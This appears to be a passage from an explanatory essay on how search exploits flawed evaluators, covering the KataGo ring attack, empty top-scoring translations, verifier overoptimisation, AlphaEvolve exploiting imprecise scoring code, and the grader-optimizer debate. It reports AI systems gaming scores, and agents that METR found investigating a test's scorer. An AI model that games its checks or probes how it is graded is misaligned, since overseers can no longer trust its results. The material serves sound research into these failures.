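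Agrawal and colleagues think the original predictor's cost is too bumpy. As the actions change, it passes through many false low points where a gradient search can get stuck. Adversarial training smoothed the cost, but training on the planner's plans did not. They conclude that more data alone won't make gradient-based planning work. But they tested this with only 500 to 6,000 of the planner's trajectories and one pass of training, which doesn't rule out that many more rounds would have helped. Game-playing programs go through far more rounds of this kind.

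### Why more search usually helps in Go

AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, searches with an imperfect evaluator, and so do the programs modelled on it. One of these, KataGo, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues studied it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They estimated that KataGo without search plays about as well as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 *visits* (steps of search) per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

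KataGo's network has one output that suggests moves and another that estimates the chance of winning. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. A common rule for choosing which move to explore next is to take the one with the highest value of

Q + c × √(log N / n).

Q is the average estimate over the positions already examined after that move, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N is the number of times it has visited the current position. The second term favours moves that the search has rarely tried, and c sets how strongly. KataGo uses a variant of this rule that also takes the network's suggestions into account.

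Search helps in Go partly because the program has the exact rules. It always predicts the board after a move correctly and scores finished games exactly, so only its estimates of unfinished positions can be wrong. The Wall experiment supports this explanation, since correcting the predictor's data removed most of the damage from long searches. But exact rules aren't essential. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2020, mastered Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model.

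The search can also correct its own estimates as it runs. Suppose the network gives a move a 90% chance of winning when the truth is 30%, and gives the next-best move an accurate 50%. The search explores the overrated move first and evaluates the positions that follow it. If the network evaluates those correctly, three of them are enough to bring the move's average down to (90 + 3 × 30) / 4 = 45%, below the other move's 50%. The robot planners above have no such correction, because more search only pushes the same cost lower.

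In a game, the tree also includes the opponent's replies. At those points, the search selects moves that look bad for the program, so it does not always favour errors that make the program's position look better than it is.

Training also helps, because KataGo learns its estimates from the results of games it plays against itself using search. If the search steers towards a position that looks good but isn't, KataGo tends to lose from there, and the network learns to rate such positions lower. The robot experiment in which training on the planner's own plans mostly failed used a similar approach on a much smaller scale. KataGo's training took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100, a powerful graphics processor.

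### Games where looking ahead hurts

In the early 1980s, researchers found artificial games in which programs chose worse moves when they looked further ahead, a problem they called *lookahead pathology*. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarizes later work by Nau and colleagues, who found the problem most pronounced when players had many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions often differed in their true value, and the evaluator gave only a few distinct scores.

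Looking ahead can make a program's evaluation less accurate when there are many moves and the evaluator's errors are unrelated. Suppose an evaluator scores one lost position in ten as a win, and its errors are independent. A player in a lost position has ten moves, all of which lose. If the program scores the current position directly, it has a 10% chance of scoring it as a win. If it looks one move ahead and takes the best of the ten scores, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

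Nguyen and Ramanujan looked for the same problem in Monte Carlo tree search, using artificial games in which every position is either won or lost. From a winning position, one move always keeps the win, and each of the others leads to a lost position with probability γ. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and let the search examine between 10 and 100,000 positions. More search led to worse decisions under every setting they tried when γ was 1, but almost never when γ was 0.5.

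It can happen even if the evaluator makes no mistakes. Take a game with two moves per position and γ equal to 1. The right move leads to a won position and the wrong move to a lost one. One level further down, 100% of the positions after the right move are wins, compared with 50% after the wrong move. At the next level, the figures are 50% and 25%, and then 75% and 62.5%. The gap halves with each level, so ten levels down it is about a tenth of a percentage point. A search that averages over positions at that depth gives the two moves nearly the same score. The averaging causes this, since a program that assumed the best move for each side would choose correctly from the same evaluations.

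The researchers prove this for searches that explore almost evenly, ignoring their scores. For a search of 1,000 positions, the proof requires c to be at least about 8,500, but the problem appeared at much lower values in their experiments.

They also measured γ in real chess positions, and it was above 0.9 in 40% to 50% of them. Yet deeper search was a key reason for the success of the chess computer Deep Blue. One possible explanation is that each position's score is drawn independently in the artificial games, while a chess program tends to make similar errors on neighbouring positions. If so, looking one move ahead doesn't give the program ten independent chances to overrate a move. But similar errors are also harder for search to correct, because the positions that follow an overrated move will be overrated too.

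### The attack on KataGo

KataGo had an error of this kind. Wang and colleagues trained a separate program, called an adversary, to beat it. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its own search used that copy to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. A simple rule against passing too early stopped it completely, so the researchers trained another adversary against the protected version. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

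The ring attack won all 1,000 games against KataGo without the passing rule when KataGo used no search, and 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The attack won 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million. More search lowers the attack's win rate, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on good home computers.

The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo because KataGo's network misjudges rings. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring, when search can no longer help. Searching a few moves further ahead doesn't reveal the danger earlier if the network gives high scores to every position in a long sequence.

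One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against a newer KataGo, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring attack.

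In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. For the first, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, each against the other's latest version. For the second, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, because some people suspected that the older type of network processed the board too locally to judge a large ring. In each case, they trained a new adversary against the finished defence.

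| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against an adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries used some version of the ring attack. The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo with some search beat every earlier adversary in most games, and another new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Still, each defence mostly taught the program about the rings it had already seen, even though the differences between rings are slight to a human player.

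Changing the network didn't remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which the program plays only against itself. They suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, but in the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them.

### Whether KataGo would have found the ring by itself

When KataGo plays against itself, both sides use the same network, so they share its blind spots. Suppose White has a ring of stones that Black could capture, but the network evaluates the ring as safe. Black doesn't play the moves that would capture it, so the ring survives and the result seems to confirm the network's mistake. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to find easy exploits but not hard ones.

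The adversary learned from the results of real games against KataGo, which KataGo's search doesn't have. It could discover that an odd-looking sequence wins even though KataGo's network evaluates it as losing. KataGo's search gets a real result only if it reaches the end of a game. Otherwise, it relies on the network's estimates, which contain the error.

The attack therefore shows that a planner can have a serious error that neither long training nor ten million visits will reveal. It doesn't show that KataGo steers towards that error without an adversary. People had used the program since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. The error hurts KataGo only if the opponent plays the right strange moves, and KataGo's search assumes an opponent who plays more like KataGo.

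A planner that works alone lacks this protection because it chooses every step itself. On Wall, the cross-entropy method found the predictor's error within thirty rounds without a trained adversary, because larger and larger actions kept lowering the predicted cost.

KataGo also has little to gain from a misjudged position. Its score is a chance of winning, which can't go above 100%, and an ordinary winning position already scores close to that. Imitation stones could outscore real diamonds by a factor of eighteen because nothing limited the carat count. But a limit on the score is not enough to stop a planner from exploiting its evaluator. On Wall, the distance to the goal can't fall below zero, and the planner still rejected plans that worked in favor of plans predicted to end slightly closer.

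## Systems that generate answers and score them

A robot's planner scores the predicted results of its movements. Many systems that work with language or mathematics plan more simply. One part generates candidate texts, solutions or programs, another scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. These systems usually need no predictor, because the evaluator can score the candidates directly.

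### When the best-scoring translation is empty

Translation programs had trouble with their own scores years before today's chatbots. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, studied a neural network that translates English into German one word at a time (strictly, one piece of a word). At each step, the network gives every possible next word a probability, and one of the options is a marker that ends the sentence. The probability of a whole translation y of a sentence x is the product of these numbers. Its logarithm is the score:

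log P(y | x) = Σ log P(y_j | y_1, …, y_{j−1}, x).

The same network therefore proposes the words and scores the result. In principle, the program should return the highest-scoring translation. But with 32,000 words to choose from, there are more possible translations of up to twenty words than atoms in the observable universe. Most programs instead use *beam search*, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only the n highest-scoring partial translations after each word, where n is the *beam size*. With a beam size of 1, this is greedy search, which always takes the most probable next word.

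Stahlberg and Byrne found a way to search exactly. Adding a word always lowers the score, because every probability is below one. So once a partial translation scores below a finished one, the program can drop it and every translation that begins with it. This saved enough work to find the top-scoring translation for all 2,169 sentences in a standard test set. The table compares the results. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and higher is better.

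| Search | BLEU | Length compared with human translation | Missed the top-scoring translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the translation that the network scored highest had no words in it.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the network gives each word of a good twenty-word translation a probability of 0.6. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.6^20, or about one in 27,000. If the network gives a probability of one in 10,000 to ending the sentence before the first word, the empty translation scores higher. A good ten-word translation would have a probability of about one in 165 and still score far higher than the empty one. This fits another finding by Stahlberg and Byrne, that the empty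 translation scored highest for almost every sentence longer than 40 words.

Beam search avoids the problem by accident. With a beam size of ten, the program keeps only ten ways to begin, and stopping immediately is rarely one of them. It therefore drops the empty translation before the scores of the longer ones fall below it. Wider beams bring the problem back gradually. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports an experiment in which quality peaked at a beam size of 10 and then fell as the translations became too short.

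This is passive exploitation. The fooling candidate isn't something exotic that only a clever search could find, but the shortest output there is.

Stahlberg and Byrne first tried to fix the problem by ruling out translations less than a quarter as long as the English sentence. Many of the translations the search then chose were still too short, at between 0.3 and 0.5 times the length of the English. Next, they limited the search to translations exactly as long as the human one. This search was slower, and they could run it on only about half of the sentences. On those, the BLEU score was 37.0 for beam search, 27.2 for unrestricted exact search, and 37.9 for exact search at the human translation's length. Dividing the model's score for each translation by its length, a common correction that needs no human translation, brought exact search to a BLEU score of 36.4.

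So exhaustive search did little or no harm, but also little good, once short translations were kept from scoring highest. Stahlberg and Byrne don't think correcting for length repairs the underlying model. A larger, better-tuned network scored the empty translation highest less often, but still did so for 25.8% of sentences.

### School mathematics and the four-hundredth solution

A translation network scores its own words, but Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a separate evaluator in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps to solve. To propose solutions, they trained a GPT-3 model further on some of the problems. They had it write 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. A second network, the verifier, learned from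 these marks to estimate the probability that a solution is right.

For each new problem, the system wrote 100 solutions and submitted the one that the verifier rated highest. This improved accuracy about as much as making the language model thirty times larger. With a model of six billion parameters, accuracy kept rising as the number of solutions per problem increased to 400, then started to fall.

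Cobbe and colleagues suggest that long lists risk including "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". They infer this from the falling accuracy, but we can safely attribute the fall to the verifier's mistakes, because a longer list contains every right solution in a shorter one and a perfect verifier could never do worse with it.

At least two weaknesses could explain the verifier's mistakes. It was trained on labels that marked a solution correct if the final answer was correct, even when the reasoning was wrong. It may also have relied on rough heuristics. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that it often wasn't checking the reasoning closely, because a large proposer with a small verifier did much better than a small proposer with a large verifier. Rough heuristics tend to fail on rare solutions, which appear mostly in long lists of candidates.

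Another selection rule has several of the top-rated solutions vote on the final answer. If the system simply picks the top-rated solution, a single wrong solution can win because the verifier rated it too highly. In a vote, that solution can't win unless others reach the same wrong answer. Voting therefore gives some protection against isolated mistakes, but not against a mistake that many solutions share.

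### How many samples are too many

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used the same school problems and found that the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n selection still rose and then fell as the list of answers grew. The paper's own method, "caution", kept improving with longer lists. It uses pessimism, the reinforcement learning idea of marking down options whose value is uncertain.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, measured the same pattern for general requests to a chatbot. Their proposer was Pythia, a small open language model, which had written 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 requests. Their evaluators were much smaller reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons of two answers. In some runs, they made a quarter of these comparisons wrong to imitate disagreement between human raters. They judged the results with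 AlpacaRM, an established reward model trained on human preferences, instead of using people.

The *hacking threshold* is the list length at which true quality peaks. It varied between evaluators. When a reward model disagreed with AlpacaRM throughout, taking the first answer without ranking worked best. For other reward models, ranking longer lists raised true quality up to the threshold and then lowered it.

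They also built a simpler test in which they controlled the evaluator's error. Pythia wrote 60,000 answers to a single request. The scores were exactly right except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a worse answer. Even when only the top 5% of scores misled in this way, argmax had a clear cost by the time the list reached about 50 answers. From there on, a softer selection rule achieved about 10% more true reward. It picks answer i with probability proportional to

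e^(λ × r_i),

where r_i is the answer's score. If λ is zero, the choice is random, and if λ is very large, the rule becomes argmax. Choosing λ well requires some answers whose true quality is known, so the designer needs a better evaluator at least once, for calibration.

These experiments do not establish one safe limit for every system, so a designer who wants to know the limit has to measure it for their own proposer and evaluator.

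Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that would make this measurement easier. It says that as the list grows, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once, so a designer who finds a peak can stop looking. They state this for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too general. Suppose answers are right if their scores are in the top 10% but not the top 0.1%, or if they are in the top millionth, and all other answers are wrong. Best-of-n then gives a right answer about 10% of the time with one sample, 95% with 50, 1% with 10,000, and almost always with ten million, so quality rises, falls and rises again. The theorem does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, as it does in their constructed test. A designer would have to check whether a real reward model meets that condition.

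### The loopholes AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, differs from best-of-n selection in that it uses the scores of earlier candidates to decide what to try next. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the system on 67 problems, most of which involve finding a mathematical object that is as large, small or tightly packed as possible.

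In AlphaEvolve, the proposer is a language model that rewrites programs. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) identifies the model as Gemini and describes the programs as Python code that can be hundreds of lines long. The evaluator is ordinary code, usually written by the researchers, that runs each program and scores the result. AlphaEvolve keeps the highest-scoring programs and gives some of them back to the language model to change again.

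In what the researchers call *search mode*, each of these programs is itself a search procedure with a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of scored objects, and AlphaEvolve typically makes thousands of calls.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most problems and beat it on several. For example, it found an arrangement in eleven dimensions where 593 equal spheres touch one central sphere without overlapping. The previous best was 592.

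AlphaEvolve also found many ways to exploit its evaluators. In the researchers' first problem, it had to find a function whose overlap with shifted copies of itself stays as large as possible relative to its total size. The researchers let it propose any function and calculated the overlap by numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve from a limited number of points. If a function varies sharply between those points, the estimate can be far from the true area. In every attempt, AlphaEvolve eventually found an irregular function that exploited this and scored above 0.411, although mathematicians had already proved that no function's true value can exceed that.

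The researchers say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. The area under a step function is a sum of rectangles, so it can be calculated exactly. They used this restriction on several related problems and improved the previous bounds.

Terence Tao, one of the researchers, describes other cases in the blog post *math discovery at scale*. He writes that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding exploits, such as degenerate solutions or approximate ones that the scoring code rated too highly. One problem was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. The first version of the code accepted distances that were only approximately equal. Putting several corners almost on top of one another can satisfy such a check, since their distances from any other corner are then nearly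 the same.

The table lists more weak points in the scoring code and what Georgiev and colleagues did about them. In most cases they describe a precaution, not an exploit AlphaEvolve had already used.

| Object | Weak point in the score | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A function that should change sign for the last time as early as possible | Rounding can hide a change of sign | A slower check that uses exact fractions |
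| A polynomial whose size should stay nearly constant around a circle | The code looks only at selected points on the circle | A check of the finished polynomials at more points |
| Triangles that should cover as little area as possible | The code relies on a geometry library | A second calculation of the area by dense sampling |
| Spheres that must not overlap | The code tolerates tiny overlaps | A proof that overlaps this small can be removed |
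| Points spread evenly over a sphere in an exact sense | The code accepts errors below 10^−8 | None yet; proof that an exact solution lies nearby remains future work |
| A counterexample to a conjecture about graphs | Constant functions almost count as counterexamples | A penalty for being close to constant |

The proof about spheres is the most thorough repair, because it replaces an approximate score with a guarantee. The penalty for constant functions addresses the kind of failure seen in the empty translation, where a trivial output scores almost as well as, or better than, a real answer.

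The researchers could have avoided some of these weak points by scoring only exact success, but then the search would have had less information to guide it. One problem asks for cylinders that all touch one another. A score that counts the touching pairs is hard to exploit, but it gives no credit for a pair that almost touches. When the researchers scored the distances between cylinders instead, the search was faster and more successful. Designers often have to choose between a score that guides the search well and one that is hard to exploit.

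A surprising score can also mean that the designers were wrong, rather than that the system found a loophole. In a problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which pairs of numbers satisfied a certain inequality. They asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that ruled out all the other pairs. It couldn't rule out some of them, and the researchers then realized they had overlooked the requirement that the polynomial's roots add up to zero. They revised their conjecture to fit AlphaEvolve's results, and another mathematician later proved the new inequalities.

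The direction of the search also depends on more than the score. On another problem, AlphaEvolve got stuck at mediocre constructions until the researchers told it that a better size was possible. It immediately found much better ones with this one hint and the same evaluator. Like the shortcuts in planning, the hint worked by changing the proposals.

It isn't clear whether AlphaEvolve's cheating was passive or active. The language model may have written irregular functions for no particular reason, and selection then kept the ones that the integration overrated. Or it may have found a weakness in the integration and written functions to exploit it. Georgiev and colleagues describe the results as cheating, but the high scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

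### Searching against an exact checker

Some of AlphaEvolve's problems offered no such loopholes. One was to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every whole number from 1 to some n. The checker only subtracts whole numbers, so it does no rounding or approximation. After the researchers gave AlphaEvolve the code for a known construction, it lowered the best known bound from 2.6571 to 2.6390, and they report no cheating.

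FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, contrasts more clearly with the school mathematics verifier. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that it evolved programs that construct *cap sets* larger than the best known ones. A cap set is a set of points on a special kind of grid, no three of which lie on a line. A computer can check every group of three, so no set with a forbidden line can pass. FunSearch could therefore draw millions of samples from its language model, and a bad one only wasted computing. Cobbe and colleagues' system got worse after 400 samples because each new one was another chance for the verifier to give a wrong answer a high score.

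The 2026 paper proposes measuring progress on problems like these, which are hard to solve but have deterministic verifiers. A deterministic verifier always gives the same candidate the same score, which makes results reproducible, but the verifier may still be inexact. The code that AlphaEvolve exploited with irregular functions was also deterministic, and it would have given the same impossible score every time.

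Proof assistants such as Lean extend exact checking from finite objects to general theorems. In *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, Hartnett describes how mathematicians can use them to divide a problem into small pieces, solve the pieces separately and put them back together, confident that each is correct. A system that searches for proofs can do the same, trying any number of steps, because Lean rejects the invalid ones.

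Georgiev and colleagues wanted AlphaEvolve to find a construction that works for infinitely many prime numbers, but their evaluator could test each program on only a limited number of primes. In one related experiment, AlphaEvolve slightly improved its score with tricks that happened to work well for small primes. A high score therefore did not prove that a construction worked in general, so they used Lean to settle whether it did.

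The researchers gave one of AlphaEvolve's constructions to Deep Think, another Google system, which derived a formula for its size and a proof in ordinary mathematical language. They compared the formula with the sizes they had calculated for several primes. A third system, AlphaProof, then turned the argument into a Lean proof. This was possible only because the argument was fairly elementary and Lean's library already contained the facts it needed. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves, a much more advanced subject, and AlphaProof couldn't formalize it, so the researchers had to check it by hand.

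The remaining risk is a formal statement that leaves out a condition. Suppose someone asks a system to prove or refute in Lean the claim that no natural numbers satisfy x³ + y³ = z³, without saying that they must be positive. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so the system can refute the claim with 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean will correctly accept the refutation. A wide search is likely to find this, since it is far easier than proving what the person had in mind. But the mistake is in one short statement, unlike the mistakes of a learned verifier, which are spread over an enormous number of possible answers.

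### What makes a wide search safe

A search fails when it reaches a bad candidate that outscores all the good ones it finds. The width of the search doesn't determine by itself whether this happens. In translation, exact search gave good or bad results depending on whether short translations could get the highest score.

If designers can describe the bad candidates that score well, they can often exclude them. Designers of translation systems can correct for length, and mathematicians can allow only step functions. Cobbe and colleagues could tell from falling accuracy that their verifier was making mistakes on long lists of solutions, but not which solutions it would overrate on the next problem. They could shorten the list or take a vote among several solutions, but they had no simple rule for removing the bad ones.

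A second, stricter check helps if it is available when the system has to answer. Georgiev and colleagues could use a fast, rough score during the search and a slower, stricter one for the finished object. A system solving a new school problem has no answer key to check against. Even where a strict final check exists, it can only reject a bad winner. If every leading candidate exploits the same flaw, the check rejects them all and the designer has no solution, as would have happened in AlphaEvolve's first problem. A rough score is good enough to guide a search only if real solutions can still rank first, or at least remain among the candidates that reach the strict check.

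## Whether using an evaluator means aiming at its score

A robot that picks the plan with the best predicted score may contain no representation of its own scoring. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the argument about evaluators conflates two situations, which he labels A and B. In A, one part of a planner lists plans and another part grades them. In B, the planner's world model also includes the grader, and the planner chooses plans for getting a high grade from it.

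Byrnes considers A almost a tautology. He says that in a person, the grader is roughly the feeling that something is a good idea, so A just means that people do what they feel motivated to do. B is false of most people. It describes a hedonist who thinks about how to have pleasant thoughts and does whatever will produce them.

Suppose a woman is choosing between a holiday in the mountains and one by the sea. The sea appeals to her more, so she books it. She used her evaluator to choose, but her plan aims at a holiday by the sea rather than at a high score from the evaluator. She would therefore have no reason to take a pill that made the thought of staying at home feel even better.

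When Byrnes put this to Turner, Turner couldn't find anything they disagreed on. He had not meant to rule out A, and after they talked more he added his clarification of what a grader-optimizer is. So both accept that a planner can have an evaluator without aiming at its score. The remaining dispute is over how easily A turns into B, and how much safety a planner gains by avoiding B.

### Tampering, bad predictions and false diamonds

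The diamond company's planner scores a plan p by S(p) = E(M(p)), where M predicts the plan's consequences and E evaluates them. Suppose the planner learns that E is a program on an office computer, and considers editing it so that it always returns a billion. M predicts an empty vault and a computer that shows a billion. The current, unedited E counts the carats in the predicted vault and gives the plan zero. The planner therefore still prefers the gas chamber, even though it could change its evaluator. Tampering would win only if E scored the number on the computer.

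The planning-module answer expects planners to search for their evaluators' flaws, but it agrees that a planner would reject tampering with its own mind. An agent that wants a million dollars could make itself believe it had them. But while planning, it evaluates that future with its current value function, and rejects it because the money isn't there. The answer does expect trouble if the value function happens to rate counterfeit money as highly as real money, because the agent could then plan to print counterfeits.

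The mine scored well because the predictor was wrong about the ore. In a discussion of Turner's essays with Rohin Shah, Charles Foster made a distinction that helps with this case. A planner can aim at E(M(p)), the score of the outcome it predicts, or at the score E would give to the outcome that really follows. Suppose the company can drill test holes before it buys the mine. A planner that aims at the score of the real outcome has a reason to drill, because a mine without ore produces no diamonds. If the planner aims at E(M(p)) instead, it has a reason not to drill, since an accurate prediction could only lower the mine's inflated score. Foster uses the term grader-optimizer only for planners that aim at E(M(p)).

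Both planners may use the same formula to rank their plans, because neither can see the future and E(M(p)) is the best estimate available. They differ in whether they treat an error in that estimate as a problem. But if E itself accepts the imitation stones, neither planner has a reason to test them.

### How a score could become the goal

Byrnes sees obvious reasons why using an evaluator might lead to aiming at its score in powerful agents that learn from rewards and have a world model, but he doesn't think it must. At least two things would have to happen. The world model would have to represent the evaluator well enough to predict its output, and training would have to make that predicted output affect the agent's choices. Better world models make accurate prediction more likely, but they don't make the prediction affect what the agent chooses.

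Turner thinks that whether an agent proposes plans to exploit its evaluator depends on how it was trained. If training has taught an agent to seek a high score from a diamond-grader, the agent will also have learned tricks that work on that grader, and it will readily propose plans such as studying how the grader works. An agent that has learned to care about diamonds will mostly propose plans involving diamonds, and Turner would be surprised if it proposed an attack on its own evaluator.

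Training a model heavily to improve a score does not by itself make that score the model's goal. One commenter gave the example of GPT-3, an early language model trained extensively to reduce its errors in predicting text. According to the commenter, GPT-3 doesn't select easily predictable text when someone lets it choose its next training data. This is modest evidence, because GPT-3 did little planning.

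Foster suggests looking at what an agent's decisions depend on. In CoinRun, a video game that researchers use to test learning agents, the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, the agent may learn to go for the coin or to go right. Researchers can find out which it learned by moving the coin.

That test works poorly on an evaluator inside the planner. If an engineer alters the diamond company's evaluator so that it prefers quartz, the planner will start making quartz whether it was aiming at the stones themselves or at a high score, because the evaluator determines which stones it pursues. To tell which it was aiming at, the engineer would have to look at the planner's reasoning, or at choices such as whether it drills the test holes.

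There is better evidence that agents take an interest in scorers outside the system. In 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported on agents that investigated how a test's scorer worked. That scorer, however, was an object in the world, like the company's vault, and an agent might investigate it just because its own evaluator gave doing well on the test a high rating. The behaviour fits A, but we can't tell from it whether the agents also looked for flaws in how they judged their own plans.

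### The Liemonds exchange

Liemonds are fake diamonds that an agent's value function scores as if they were real. The answer's author stipulated that they are so easy to make in bulk that an agent could score many times higher with Liemonds than with any possible quantity of diamonds. Would an agent trained to get diamonds make Liemonds?

The author thinks a capable planning module would exploit its value function. The module uses a good model of the world to raise the function's score, so it will find any obvious way of doing that. An agent that can think of making money by opening a restaurant or a printing shop can also think of counterfeiting, which is much like running a printing shop. People come up with such plans too. Someone who cares about saving lives might decide to freeze people's heads so that their minds can later run on a computer. In evolutionary terms this is a bizarre hack,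 since the people in the computer have no genes. Nothing in that person's past experience rewarded anything like it.

A commenter replied that this misdescribes what the agent searches for. The agent may well have a general search routine, but it uses the routine to find ways to achieve goals such as "find food" or "get diamonds". The routine would look for Liemonds only if its goal were the highest possible output from the value function. Diamonds and Liemonds also come from different processes. An agent that fails to make a diamond gets worthless grit and is very unlikely to get a Liemond. If it asks jewellers and reads books about diamonds, it learns about diamonds. Each success strengthens the habits that led to it, so the plans it considers increasingly involve real diamonds.

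The author pointed out that this agent does treat diamonds and Liemonds differently, so the difference must be stored somewhere, in this case in which plans the search leaves out. The author called these omissions "patches" and doubted that they would hold up in a new environment any better than the value function itself, since it would take luck for the search to leave out exactly the plans that the value function misjudges. The commenter rejected the word "patches", arguing that there are so many possible plans that any useful planner must leave out nearly all of them, and that an agent that looks where it expects to find diamonds is just searching competently.

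They made more progress when they discussed particular designs. The commenter was willing to say that an agent optimizes its value function if it runs a tree search and takes the action with the highest expected value. They also agreed about a planner that samples an entire future history h with probability

P(h) = e^(U(h)/T) / Σ e^(U(h′)/T),

where U(h) is the value it gives to that history, the sum covers all possible histories, and T is a small number that controls how strongly it favours high values. If U were the diamond company's carat score and T were 1,000 carats, a history with 40,000 carats of imitations would be about 10^16 times as likely as one with 2,200 carats from the gas chamber. The commenter accepted that such a planner needs a value function without exploitable flaws, and denied that anyone should build planners that way or could do so efficiently. The author replied that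 some world models allow efficient sampling from this formula.

They disagreed about actor-critic agents, in which one network chooses actions and learns from a second network's estimates of their value. The commenter thinks the first network repeats the kinds of actions that earned good feedback in situations it has been in, rather than searching for the second network's highest estimate, and that it never received feedback for making counterfeits. The author thinks the feedback passes on the second network's flaws. If the second network overrates blue diamonds, the first will learn to favour blueness, and one day it may find a bucket of blue paint and start painting diamonds. The exchange does not rule out either outcome, and which one happens would depend on how the first network generalizes.

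### Which assumptions decide the case

The commenter compared a sensible planner to someone who has a program generate 10,000 realistic images and keeps the five that a face detector rates highest. The detector would rate certain patterns of noise above any face, but the program rarely produces them, so the commenter would bet that all five images show faces. The author agreed, but only for limited selection. Choosing one image from 10,000 applies about 13 bits of selection, which is safe as long as the program would need more than that to yield an image that fools the detector.

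It therefore matters a great deal whether the planner tries to maximize its total score. The commenter suggested that an agent would probably settle on a plan for real money before it ever considered counterfeiting, and the author answered that smart agents compare several plans. Suppose that one proposal in a hundred is a real plan for at least 2,000 carats, and one in a million is a plan for imitations. If f is the chance that a proposal is a fooling plan and g the chance that it is a good real one, a planner that takes the first plan to score at least 2,000 carats chooses a fooling plan with probability

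f / (f + g),

which is about one in 10,000 here. It considers about a hundred plans on average, and ranking a hundred plans would carry the same risk. But a planner that wants the highest total has a reason to continue. If it ranks a million plans, it will probably come across the imitations and choose them.

It also matters how close the false diamonds are to ordinary plans. If imitations came up as often as good plans for real diamonds, even the planner that stops early would choose them half the time. A planner could easily come across real imitations without looking for a flaw in anything, since a book about artificial gems may well discuss cubic zirconia alongside laboratory-grown diamond.

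What happens then depends on what the evaluator responds to. The world model may correctly record that cubic zirconia is not diamond. If the evaluator responds to that record, the planner will pass over the zirconia. If it responds only to clarity, hardness and brilliance, the planner will order the zirconia anyway. The commenter mostly imagines an agent whose goal is attached to its concept of a diamond, and which refines that concept as it learns more. The author stipulates a value function that keeps accepting Liemonds. Given that stipulation and a planner that maximizes its total score over a wide search, the author's conclusion follows even if the planner has no interest in the evaluator. The commenter's conclusion is more plausible for a planner that looks for diamonds, considers few plans and would have to go far out of its way to discover Liemonds.

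### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah objects that a planner that aims at the world can do just as much damage as one that aims at its evaluator's score. Turner's value-child cares about working hard, but Shah asks why the child's mother didn't end up with "almost-value-child", who cares about doing difficult things and enrols in harder and harder courses while his marks get worse. Similarly, a trainer who mistakes a picture of diamonds for diamonds may reward the agent for it, and the agent may come to value pictures of diamonds. If the trainer rewards plans that the agent thinks of as ways to make pretty, transparent rocks, the agent may one day fill the universe with quartz. It would then be pursuing the wrong thing, with all the search power that Turner worries about in the other design, without fooling any grader.

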